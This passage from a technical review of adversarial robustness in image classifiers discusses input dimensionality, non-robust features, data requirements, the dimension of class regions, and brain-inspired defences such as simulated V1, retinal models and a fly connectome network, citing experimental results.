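The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers that do not widen much towards the output, and smooth activation functions, which rules out ReLU. For fully connected random networks, others have proved that adversarial examples exist at any width. Widening an untrained network therefore cannot make it robust. Training might make it robust, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients shrank on training images while they grew on test images. They suggest that networks tend to return to their initial fragility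 away from the examples they have learned.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, varied image size by shrinking large photographs to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They trained 192 networks across three datasets, four architectures and four training or defence methods. For each network, they found the smallest mean squared change that fooled it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table shows their results for the most robust network at each size, converted into brightness steps per value and total L2 distance.

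| Images | Typical change per value, 64 pixels | Typical change per value, 400 pixels | Total L2 change, 64 pixels | Total L2 change, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 steps | 1.7 steps | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 steps | 1.9 steps | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated pictures, sorted by generator | 2.2 steps | 0.4 steps | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The change per value fell by a factor of 2.4 to 4.8, so attacks on larger images are harder to see. But the total L2 distance to an adversarial example increased in all three datasets. If the rule for untrained networks held exactly, the total would have stayed constant and the change per value would have fallen by a factor of 6.25. The change per value in trained networks therefore fell as predicted, but the networks were somewhat more robust than the rule implies. Most of the networks in the table had undergone adversarial training, which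 did not remove the dependence on image size in this experiment.

### Whether high dimension makes robustness impossible

A stronger claim is that no classifier of any size could be robust in so many dimensions. It rests on concentration of measure, the tendency of almost all points in a high-dimensional space to lie close to any large region. If a region fills at least half of a cube with sides of length 1, at most a fraction e^(−πε²) of the cube lies further than ε from it. In any number of dimensions, this limit is about 4% for ε = 1 and 3.5 in a million for ε = 2. A distance of 2 is small compared with the typical distance between two random points in the cube, which is 23 for CIFAR-10 and 158 for ImageNet.

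A class that fills less than half of the cube leaves more than half to the other classes, so nearly every point in the cube is close to one of them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe a theorem in which Shafahi's group turned this into a statement about images. For an image drawn from class i, the probability that a classifier already gets it wrong or has an adversarial example within ε is at least

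1 − Uᵢ e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

Uᵢ is the peak density of the class and equals 1 if the class's images are spread evenly over the cube. The formula does not include the classifier's size or training.

Images of one class are far from evenly spread, though. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted a box around the images in each class, aligned with the directions in which they vary most, and measured its volume. For vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average volume was about e^(−0.80 × 3,072), or 10^(−1,067). If the class lies inside that box, its peak density is at least 10^1,067, and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 28, which is more than the typical distance between two random images. At 96 by 96 pixels, the volume shrinks even faster with each added dimension.

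The box probably understates the variety of a class, because the researchers made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating and otherwise altering a few hundred originals. But the true volume would have to be hundreds of orders of magnitude larger for the theorem to be informative at ordinary perturbation budgets. Pal and colleagues (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class occupies an exponentially small volume, and that one does exist if the classes are also far enough apart. Image classes seem to meet the first condition, but nobody has been able to check the second.

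High-dimensional input also cannot explain why networks are so much easier to fool than people, because human vision has high-dimensional input too, from the millions of light receptors in the eye. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, make this objection to a similar theorem, whose proponents apply its bounds to the human visual system. Adversarially trained networks raise the same problem, because they resist many attacks on the same images.

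An attacker can therefore exploit high input dimension only if a network responds to many small changes at once, so dimension alone does not seem to rule out robustness. Its effect also combines with that of network size. In Bubeck and Sellke's law, for example, every extra dimension increases the number of parameters that a smooth fit requires.

### Predictive patterns that people do not see

Networks may respond to many small changes because doing so helps them classify. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the class. People don't notice these patterns, but training a network only for accuracy does nothing to discourage it from using them.

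They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. This is broader than a direction in a layer, the meaning used for superposition. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

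E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is a non-robust feature. For example, if dog photographs had a faint texture that changed pixel brightness by one step, a network could use it to recognise dogs. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to eight steps could then erase the texture or add it to a photograph of a cat.

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case in which the best possible classifier is fragile. For example, two classes might differ in two measurements. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average in the first class divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. It is right 98.7% of the time on clean data, but an L2 perturbation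 of 0.2 reduces this to 9%. A classifier that uses only the first measurement is right 84% of the time on clean data and 79% under the same attack. Standard training would not prefer this more robust classifier, however much data or capacity were available.

Their main experiment tests whether networks use such features. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they chose a wrong class, perturbed the image by an L2 distance of at most 0.5 until a standard ResNet-50 assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the new training set looks almost identical to the old one, except that the labels are wrong. They trained a new network on it from scratch and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

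| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on clean images from nine groups of ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, with each class relabelled as the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The result in the last row is the most striking, because the visible content of the training images is consistently paired with the wrong label. Every training picture of a frog has the label "horse", so a network that learned what frogs look like would call every frog in the test set a horse. The network was right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned must also be present in ordinary photographs. The fixed relabelling also addresses a weakness of the random version, in which the perturbations can carry a small amount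 of visible information about the new label.

A companion experiment removed non-robust features from the data. For each training image, the researchers started from a different, randomly chosen image and altered it until both images produced nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Standard training on the altered images produced a network with good clean accuracy and substantial robustness on ordinary test images. When the researchers used a standard network to make the alterations instead, the network trained on those images had almost no robustness. Changing the data alone can therefore make a network of the same size more robust, although making that data required a network that was already robust.

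Non-robust features can also explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed relabelling. The ResNet-50's attacks most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from its perturbations.

### Disputes over non-robust features

Some adversarial examples do not depend on non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others. A new network trained on these perturbations learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also distinguishes attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit quirks of a particular decision boundary. The mislabelling experiment shows that non-robust features are enough to make a network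 vulnerable, but not how much of its vulnerability they cause.

Researchers also dispute whether these features are real properties of the images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes that a truly useful feature should help under several kinds of training. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), it concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts that help only in supervised training, where every image has a label. That would make the training objective part of the cause, along with the data. *Natural Jammers* also identifies unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the standard networks on those images. Non-robust features seem common outside everyday photographs too, since *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports them in medical data.

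Non-robust features may also be more closely related to visible features than they seem. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suspected that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible ones, such as a cat's whiskers. To test this, they trained a network on perturbed images with random labels, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, so that it should have learned only non-robust features. They then showed it images rebuilt to contain only the features of an adversarially trained network. It scored 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10, compared with the 10% expected if the two kinds of feature were unrelated.

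With the fixed relabelling, which rules out leaked visible information, the score was 11% to 14%, so the evidence for CIFAR-10 is weak. But on nine groups of ImageNet classes, the score with the same control was 22% to 24%, where chance is 11%. Springer and colleagues' networks also learned much less from the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images than those of Ilyas and colleagues. They scored 46.8% and 21.9% on clean test images, compared with 63.3% and 43.7%, so the size of the effect evidently depends on the details of training.

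The non-robust features account competes with the claim that networks are fragile because they lack capacity, since even an ideal classifier would use non-robust features if trained only for accuracy. It is easier to reconcile with superposition. In Elimadi's toy network, adversarial training removed weak features that had interfered with the others more than the features it kept did.

The mislabelling experiment is consistent with both explanations. An attack that exploits interference still adds some of the target class's own pattern, and a new network could learn from that pattern. In the example with four classes and two units, a quarter of the change in the lead came from the target's own input.

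### How many examples robustness takes

Schmidt and colleagues argue that a dataset can be large enough to train an accurate classifier but too small to train a robust one. They prove this for a simple two-class problem. Each example is a vector of d numbers, equal to +θ or −θ depending on its class, plus random noise. The entries of θ have a typical size of 1, and the noise in each entry is of order d^(1/4), which is about 7 for d = 3,072. The learner must estimate θ from examples.

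One example is enough to classify new ones with at most 1% error if the noise is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4). Each entry of the example is a poor estimate of the matching entry of θ, but the small agreements add up over thousands of entries. Using the example as the weight vector gives a typical score of about d. An attacker who may change each entry by ε can shift this score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Most of that sum comes from noise, so the shift is of order εd^(5/4). This exceeds the score once ε is larger than about d^(−1/4).

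Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. To bring it down to the size of the signal takes about √d examples, or 55 for d = 3,072. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this is close to the minimum for any learning method. For a fixed ε,

n ≥ c ε² √d / log d

where c is a constant. With fewer examples, the attacker can subtract the learner's best estimate of θ from each example of one class and add it to each example of the other. The two classes then look alike to the learner. Because the bound holds for every possible classifier, a larger network would not help.

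Real data seem to behave similarly. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 until it fitted almost all of the attacked training images, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%. The network was large enough to be robust on the images it had seen, but this robustness generalised poorly. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

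The number of examples needed also depends on the kind of data. If every entry is either +1 or −1, rounding each entry to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is enough again. MNIST digits are nearly black and white. Adding a fixed first layer that applies thresholds to their pixels reduced the network's capacity, but it also greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colours vary continuously.

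A shortage of data fits well with the large gains that Wu, Song and colleagues obtained from artificial images without enlarging their network. In Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling law, data and network size have to grow together. Ilyas and colleagues regard the need for more data as a consequence of their own account, because a network that must ignore non-robust features gets less information from each image. But more data is unlikely to solve the problem completely, since networks trained on hundreds of millions of artificial samples still fail on about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images.

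### Class regions that nearly fill image space

A standard network will confidently call many images of pure noise a cat. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, see this as the root of the problem. For each class c, they define the network's perceptual manifold as the set of all images that it confidently assigns to that class:

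{ x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

Here D is the number of input values and p(c | x) is the probability that the network assigns to class c. If this set extends in almost every direction through image space, any photograph of a dog is close to some image that the network classifies as a cat.

To sample the set, they start from an image of random noise and repeatedly change its pixels in the direction that raises the probability of the class, keeping all values between 0 and 1. They stop as soon as the probability passes 0.9. After collecting many samples, they find the independent directions in which the samples vary and the variance λⱼ along each. The participation ratio summarises these variances as an effective number of dimensions:

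(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

Like the effective rank in GRAPE, this ratio equals 50 if the samples vary equally in just 50 directions. Each direction with a small variance adds little to the ratio. For example, ten directions with variance 1 and 3,062 with variance 0.001 give a ratio of 17, so a low ratio does not mean that the samples lie on a thin surface.

| Network | Input values D | Participation ratio of a class region | Participation ratio of photographs of one class |
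|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, images of CIFAR-10 size | 3,072 | about 2,650 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

CLIP learns to match images with captions instead of assigning fixed labels, and its training set is huge, but it still had the problem. Its region for a string of random letters was as large as its region for "a photo of a bedroom". A second measure, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 dimensions for the standard CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

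To connect dimension with vulnerability, they model a class region as a filled ellipsoid that extends in d of the D directions and is completely flat in the rest. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max{ 0, √(d/6) − R }²

where R is the root mean square of its radii. Each coordinate of a random image differs from the ellipsoid's centre by an amount with variance 1/6. In the D − d flat directions, the ellipsoid cannot reach towards the image, so each of these adds 1/6. In the other d directions, the image typically lies √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers a distance R of that. In their simulation for CIFAR-10, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a region of few dimensions to about 50 for one that extends in all 3,072.

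The researchers tested two predictions of the hypothesis on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with a wide range of robust accuracies. More robust networks should have class regions of lower dimension, and those regions should lie further from a random image. Both predictions held. The squared distance was about 600 for the regions of lowest dimension and fell towards zero for those of highest dimension. Distances from photographs were only slightly smaller than distances from noise, and ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

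Samples from the class regions also became more meaningful. Samples from a network with a robust accuracy of 71.07% included a recognisable deer, dog and horse, drawn from regions with participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140. Samples from a network with a robust accuracy of 43.21% still looked like noise, and its class regions had participation ratios from 1,397 to 3,016. A network can therefore be considerably robust even when its class regions are very large.

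### Whether large regions cause the vulnerability

These results are correlational. Most of the robust networks became robust through adversarial training, which pushes decision boundaries away from images and could shrink the class regions as a side effect. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension of its class regions.

The sampling method may also create part of the correlation. If a class region lies very close to every noise image, the search barely changes the images, and the samples remain mostly noise. Noise varies equally in all directions, so its participation ratio is close to 3,072. A small distance would then cause a high measured dimension, not result from it as proposed. In a robust network, the search has to change the image much more, and the changes for one class are likely to share a few directions.

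The confidence threshold is also a problem, because standard networks are often at least 95% confident on CIFAR-10 test images, while robust ones are typically 60% to 70% confident on those they classify correctly. A threshold of 0.9 therefore selects ordinary images for a standard network and unusually clear ones for a robust network. Multiplying all the class scores by a constant would also change which images pass the threshold, without changing any prediction. So the region's dimension at a fixed confidence cannot by itself determine how robust a network is.

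The comparison with people uses photographs to represent everything a person would accept as a cat, but people also accept drawings, odd colours and heavily speckled pictures. Adding noise as strong as the sampler's starting noise to CIFAR-10 photographs would raise their participation ratio from 10 to roughly 50. That is still far below the 3,060 of standard networks, so the contrast with them probably holds. The contrast with the most robust networks, which have a ratio of 250, is much less certain. Nobody has sampled the human region by the same method, which would mean altering noise until a person confidently sees a cat.

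The ellipsoid model supports the general idea better than the numbers. Even when the region extends in every dimension, a squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, 14 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The model also gives almost the same distance for a region of 250 dimensions (21.7) as for one of 10 (22.6), if both have radii like those in the simulation. According to the model, then, the most robust networks should have little left to gain. An attack also starts from a photograph and exploits the shape of the nearby boundary, which a region's overall dimension does not describe.

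Salvatore and colleagues think that non-robust features cannot account for their findings, because robust networks do more than ignore certain patterns. They have a point, since a network that simply ignored a pattern would accept images with any amount of it, which would extend the class region in that direction. But the two accounts are compatible if non-robust features cause networks to classify noise as a cat. Network size may matter as well, since enclosing a class in a small region could take more capacity than drawing a boundary between two classes. Comparing the 18 networks does not show whether size matters, because they also differ in data and training method.

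A direct test would be to train networks to give low confidence to noise and other meaningless images, without showing them any attacked photographs. If their class regions shrank but AutoAttack still fooled them on almost every image, oversized regions could not be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability.

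## Which properties of biological vision might give robustness

To learn what protects biological vision, researchers build one of its properties into an artificial network and then attack the network. They have tried the way cortex spreads information across its neurons, cortical noise, the layout of the retina and, in one case, the measured wiring of an insect's visual system. Several of these make networks more robust, but mostly against very small perturbations, and some of the gains vanish when the attack accounts for the added component.

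### Neurons, connections and parameters

A convolutional network uses each weight at many positions in the image, whereas a brain has to grow each connection separately. The first layer of ResNet-50, for example, has 9,408 weights and applies each of them at 12,544 positions, which makes about 118 million connections. Comparing the brain's synapse count with a classifier's parameter count therefore doesn't show that the classifier is too small.

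The fruit fly allows an exact comparison because anatomists have mapped the synapses of its visual system. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares FlyNet, a simulation of this system, with two control models that lack the measured wiring.

| Model | Neurons | Connections | Parameters adjusted in training |
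|---|---|---|---|
| FlyNet (measured wiring) | 45,669 | 1.51 million | 734 |
| Dense control | 45,669 | 7.51 million | 11,593 |
| Pruned control | 45,669 | 1.51 million | 1.51 million |

The pruned control has a fifth as many connections as the dense one but 130 times as many parameters, so which model is bigger depends on whether we count connections or parameters. FlyNet has few parameters because the anatomy fixes which neurons connect and by how many synapses. Training sets only a few properties of each cell type and the strength of each type of connection. The count of 734 parameters therefore excludes the information in the wiring, which evolution and development supplied.

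Theories of robustness also differ in which measure of size matters. In Bubeck and Sellke's law, the parameter count limits how many functions training can choose among, so fixed connections do not count. Nobody knows how many synapses in a primate's brain can change independently through experience. For superposition, the relevant measure is the number of neurons per feature, and nobody has counted a brain's features either. A brain's larger number of synapses is therefore weak evidence that classifiers are fragile because they are small.

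### How visual cortex spreads information over its neurons

Each cortical neuron would add new information if it varied independently of the others, but thousands that all rose and fell together would carry only as much information as one. The more redundant the neurons are in this sense, the more of the variance in their activity falls in the first few principal components, which are uncorrelated patterns of joint activity ranked by how much of the total variance each accounts for.

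Stringer's group (2019) measured this in mice. According to Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, the group recorded about 10,000 neurons in primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision, while the animals viewed large sets of images, including 2,800 from ImageNet. The variance λₙ of the nth component followed a power law:

λₙ ∝ n^(−α), with α close to 1

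The exponent α sets a trade-off. With 1,000 components, the first ten hold this share of the variance:

| Spectrum | Share held by the first ten components |
|---|---|
| Flat (α = 0) | 1% |
| 1/n (α = 1) | 39% |
| 1/n² (α = 2) | 94% |

A flat spectrum has no redundancy and can encode many fine differences between images, but tiny changes to an image can greatly alter the response. A steep spectrum keeps the response stable, but images that differ only in detail produce nearly the same activity. The 1/n spectrum lies between these extremes.

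Stringer's group also proved how slow the fall can be. If the images vary along d dimensions and the number of neurons is unlimited, the response can be a smooth function of the image only if the variance falls faster than n^(−(1 + 2/d)), so that

α > 1 + 2/d

A rough argument shows where this exponent comes from. Later components respond to finer differences between images. About k^d components rise and fall up to k times across the range of images, so the nth component does so about n^(1/d) times. Its average squared slope is roughly its variance, n^(−α), multiplied by the square of n^(1/d), which gives n^(2/d − α). The sum of these squared slopes over all n is finite only if α is greater than 1 + 2/d. Otherwise, the finest components make the sum infinite.

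For large d, the threshold is just above 1, which is close to what the group measured. The cortex therefore seems to spread its activity over about as many components as a smooth code allows. But a spectrum that meets the condition does not guarantee robustness, because the theorem concerns the average slope in an infinite population, and an attacker needs only one steep direction near one image.

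### The same spectrum in artificial networks

Nassar and colleagues tested whether this spectrum makes networks robust. They trained networks on MNIST with an added penalty on every component from the tenth onward:

(λₙ/γₙ − 1)² + max(0, λₙ/γₙ − 1), where γₙ is proportional to 1/n

The first term penalises any departure from the 1/n target, and the second adds a penalty when the variance falls too slowly. Training used no attacked images.

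Imposing a 1/n spectrum made a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units considerably more robust to both the one-step attack and 40-step PGD. In a fully connected network with three hidden layers, imposing the spectrum on the last layer alone made no difference, but imposing it on all three helped. In a small convolutional network, imposing it on the last layer was enough to improve robustness. Nassar and colleagues also forced a flat spectrum on the middle layer of the fully connected network. This made the network less robust, and a 1/n spectrum in the last layer did not restore the lost robustness.

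These interventions are better evidence than a correlation, but a 1/n spectrum is not necessary for robustness. Networks trained with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels were more robust than those trained with the spectral penalty, and they did not have a 1/n spectrum. The choice of α = 1 is also questionable. Nassar and colleagues assumed that MNIST has many dimensions, but Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly more than 10. That would put the threshold near 1.2, so the imposed spectrum would fall too slowly to satisfy the theorem it was based on.

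Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, looked for the same pattern in networks that were already robust. They again found an exponent close to 1 in recordings from macaque V1, although the 166 neurons recorded were too few to determine its value. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 had higher exponents than the standard versions at every layer, but the robust networks' exponents were well below 1, in the range where the theory predicts a code that is not smooth.

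Across 40 ImageNet networks, 14 of them trained for robustness, accuracy under attack was only weakly correlated with the spectrum's exponent (0.36), and the correlation depended on the statistical method used to choose which layer to measure. So although adversarial training tends to steepen the spectrum, the exponent is a poor guide to how robust a network is.

Kong and colleagues found a somewhat closer link between robustness and spatial frequency tuning, which is how fine a pattern a neuron prefers. They showed the networks striped patches in ten widths and recorded which width each unit responded to most. Standard networks had many units tuned to the finest stripes, while macaque V1 has few such neurons. Networks whose preferences were more like the macaque's tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.54. Primates may resist small perturbations partly because they ignore the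 finest detail, but a correlation cannot show whether the tuning causes the robustness.

### A simulated visual cortex

How well a network predicts V1 responses is more closely related to its robustness. Dapello, Marques and colleagues, in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, found a correlation of 0.85 between the two across 30 networks, and 0.73 without the three that were adversarially trained. This led them in 2020 to replace the first layers of ordinary classifiers with a fixed model of V1, a design they call VOneNet.

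The model begins with 512 sets of striped filters, whose orientations, sizes and stripe widths follow measurements from primate neurons. Half of the units imitate simple cells, which respond to stripes in a particular position, and half imitate complex cells, which still respond when the stripes shift slightly. Each unit then adds random noise to its output, with a variance equal to its average response, roughly as real neurons do. Training adjusts only the later layers.

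The strongest attacks changed each pixel by at most one brightness step, which is a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget. The weakest changed each pixel by at most a quarter of a step. Dapello, Marques and colleagues also used small L2 and L1 budgets and averaged the results. The table includes a version of the V1 model without the noise.

| Network | Clean images | Under PGD | Common corruptions |
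|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| With V1 model | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| With V1 model, noise removed | 74.3% | 20.5% | 41.5% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |

The attack averaged ten gradient samples at every step to account for the noise, and larger perturbations eventually reduced the accuracy of the network with the V1 model to zero. Both are good signs that the gain against small perturbations is real. But the near tie with adversarial training is misleading, because the adversarially trained network had trained against perturbations four times as large as the strongest in the test. Kong and colleagues note that adversarially trained networks do better than VOneNets against larger perturbations.

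Most of the gain depends on noise, but adding the same noise to the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half of the full improvement, averaged over attacks and corruptions. The filters did not need to match V1 exactly, since accuracy under attack did not fall when Dapello, Marques and colleagues chose their properties evenly from the biological range instead of in the measured proportions. The V1 model also predicts real V1 responses about equally well with and without noise, yet its accuracy under attack differs by 31 points. Resemblance to V1, at least as measured by how well the model predicts average responses, is evidently not what makes the network robust.

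### How noise hides a perturbation

Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, examined why noise improves robustness. A noisy network's response to the same image varies from one presentation to the next, so the image produces a cloud of responses instead of a single point. A small perturbation to the image shifts the cloud. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap, and later layers often cannot distinguish responses to the perturbed image from responses to the original.

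If the perturbation shifts the average response by half a standard deviation of the noise, even the best rule for telling clean from attacked images after one viewing is wrong 40% of the time. For a shift of four standard deviations, it is wrong only 2% of the time. The researchers also trained linear classifiers to separate clean and attacked responses to the same image, and these likewise did poorly for weak attacks and well for strong ones. The protection therefore weakens as attacks get stronger.

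More noise would hide larger perturbations, but it also makes the clouds of different classes overlap. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell steadily as the researchers added noise, while accuracy under attack was highest at an intermediate level. They found a similar optimum in networks that recognise spoken words, and the best noisy network there was only slightly less robust than an adversarially trained one.

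Redundancy can also undo the masking effect of noise. Averaging 100 neurons that carry the same signal removes most of their independent noise but none of the perturbation, so a shift of half a standard deviation in each neuron becomes a shift of five standard deviations in their average, which is easy to detect. Noise in a brain could therefore hide a perturbation only if later stages cannot average the noise away, for example because neurons share much of it.

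Overlap explains only part of the benefit. When the researchers trained the visual and auditory networks with noise and switched it off for the attack, both kept part of the gain. Training with noise must therefore have changed what the later layers learned, and the noise cannot have helped merely by confusing the attack.

### The sampling and wiring of the retina

The eye samples an image densely at the centre of gaze and sparsely towards the edges, whereas a classifier normally receives an even grid of pixels. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues tested whether this difference affects robustness. They built a network that resamples the image around each of five gaze points, classifies each version and averages the class scores. A second design imitates the range of receptive-field sizes in V1 by cutting four nested squares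 from around each gaze point, shrinking them all to the same size and passing each one to a separate branch of the network.

Averaging over five views might help by itself, so they included a control that averaged an ordinary network's scores over five plain crops. They also computed gradients through the resampling, so the attack took it into account. Both designs helped against small perturbations, with gains of about 0% to 30%, depending on the dataset and attack, for L∞ budgets up to 0.02 (about 5 brightness steps). At larger budgets, neither design made a significant difference.

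Most of these tests used only 5 steps of PGD, but the gain was about the same with 20. Many also used only ten ImageNet classes, which is much easier than the full task. On all of ImageNet, retina-like sampling raised accuracy on unperturbed images from 59.5% to 62.9%. The evidence suggests a real but limited gain in robustness.

Results for another part of the retina look far better at first. Neighbouring light receptors are joined by gap junctions, channels that let electrical current pass directly between cells. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, simulated a grid with one receptor per pixel. The voltage Vᵢ of receptor i follows

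c dVᵢ/dt = −g_L (Vᵢ − E_L) + Σ g (Vⱼ − Vᵢ) + Iᵢ

where c is the cell's capacitance, Iᵢ is the current produced by light, and the first term pulls the voltage back to its resting level E_L at a rate set by g_L. The sum runs over the neighbours j. Current flows from cells with a higher voltage to cells with a lower one, at a rate set by the conductance g, so the grid smooths out differences between adjacent pixels. Each receptor's peak voltage over 300 milliseconds becomes the input to an ordinary classifier.

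On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, three classifiers with this filter scored 44% to 68% under 30-step PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.03, slightly below the usual 8/255. After training on images with random black and white specks, they scored 69% to 85%. The highest score is itself a reason for suspicion, because it would beat the 75% of the best RobustBench entry for colour images.

Yue and colleagues had computed the attacks on the classifier without the filter, then filtered the finished images. The attacker therefore did not account for the filter blurring the perturbation. When the researchers rewrote the filter as a 600-layer network and passed gradients through it, the attacks succeeded and the improvement disappeared.

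They suggest that real vision may still benefit, because the cortex sends no feedback to the retina. But an attacker needs only a model that includes the retina, not a feedback connection in the animal. Experimenters have already used stand-in models to find perturbations that affect monkeys' neurons and people's answers.

### Networks trained to match brain scans

Researchers can train a network to represent images in a more brain-like way instead of copying one component. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, analysed networks that an earlier project had trained this way, using brain scans of people viewing photographs. Each network learned to classify ImageNet pictures while its last hidden layer was trained to match the responses of one brain region. The seven regions used ranged from V1 to an area near the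 end of the object-recognition pathway.

Under L∞ PGD attacks, networks guided by later regions were more robust than those guided by earlier ones. Some control networks learned to match random numbers, and others learned to match real brain responses paired with the wrong images. The guided networks were more robust than both kinds of control, so the gain depended on the correct match between images and responses, not simply on having a second task or on the general statistics of the scans.

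Shao and colleagues then asked whether spatial frequency explains the gain, as the results from macaque V1 might suggest. They measured how the energy of each network's adversarial perturbations was spread across spatial frequencies, which indicates how coarse or fine the patterns it relies on are. The more robust networks relied more on very coarse patterns (below 3.5 cycles per image) and on a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles per image that is especially important for human recognition. Reliance on the middle band had a rank correlation of 0.98 with robustness.

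To change the networks' frequency preferences directly, the researchers scrambled parts of the training images so that only a chosen band stayed intact, which made the networks rely on that band. Relying on the middle band made them less robust, despite the near-perfect correlation. Relying on coarse patterns made them slightly more robust, but brain guidance helped much more, even though it shifted their frequency preferences much less. Networks trained to favour both bands were also less robust than those trained ordinarily.

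The preference for particular frequencies is therefore probably a side effect of learning more brain-like features. The same may be true of the link Kong and colleagues found between spatial frequency and robustness. Shao and colleagues suspect the benefit comes from how the brain arranges its responses to different images, but they do not identify which aspect matters.

### A network with the wiring of a fly

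Garcia-Duran and colleagues could test a whole circuit at once. FlyNet's neurons follow the equation

τᵢ dhᵢ/dt = −hᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼ f(hⱼ) + rᵢ + lᵢ

Here hᵢ is the voltage of neuron i, τᵢ sets how quickly it changes, rᵢ is its resting level and lᵢ is the light it receives. The function f is a ReLU, and the measured wiring determines which weights wᵢⱼ exist and how many synapses each represents. The model learned to estimate motion from an animated film. It reproduces many known response properties of fly neurons, although it was not trained on any neural recordings.

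The researchers gave FlyNet a task that matters to flies, judging whether an approaching object will hit or miss. They trained a small artificial network to do this from the activity of FlyNet's 5,768 motion-detecting T4 and T5 neurons. The attacker could repaint the object's surface but not alter its path, so even a visible change of texture left the correct answer the same. The texture also moved and grew with the object, as paint on a real one would.

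The researchers used PGD with 100 steps and five budgets for each norm, and measured robustness as the average accuracy over the range of budgets. A score of 1 means no attack caused an error. The two control models have the same kind of neurons and receive the same input as FlyNet, but learned their own connection weights. To make the pruned control, they removed the least active connections from the dense control until it had as many connections as FlyNet, then trained it further. The table also includes RAFT, a much larger motion-estimation network that refines its estimate over repeated passes, and a plain convolutional network that takes two frames at a time.

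| Model | Robustness, L2 attack | Robustness, L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|
| FlyNet | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Dense control | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Pruned control | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Convolutional network, two frames | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| RAFT, 12 passes | 0.77 | 0.79 |

FlyNet was the least robust of the three fly-like models under every adversarial attack, including one that used no gradients. It did no better than the plain convolutional network in the table. But all three scored about 0.99 with random noise on the object's texture, so FlyNet shows the familiar gap between robustness to random disturbances and robustness to worst-case ones.

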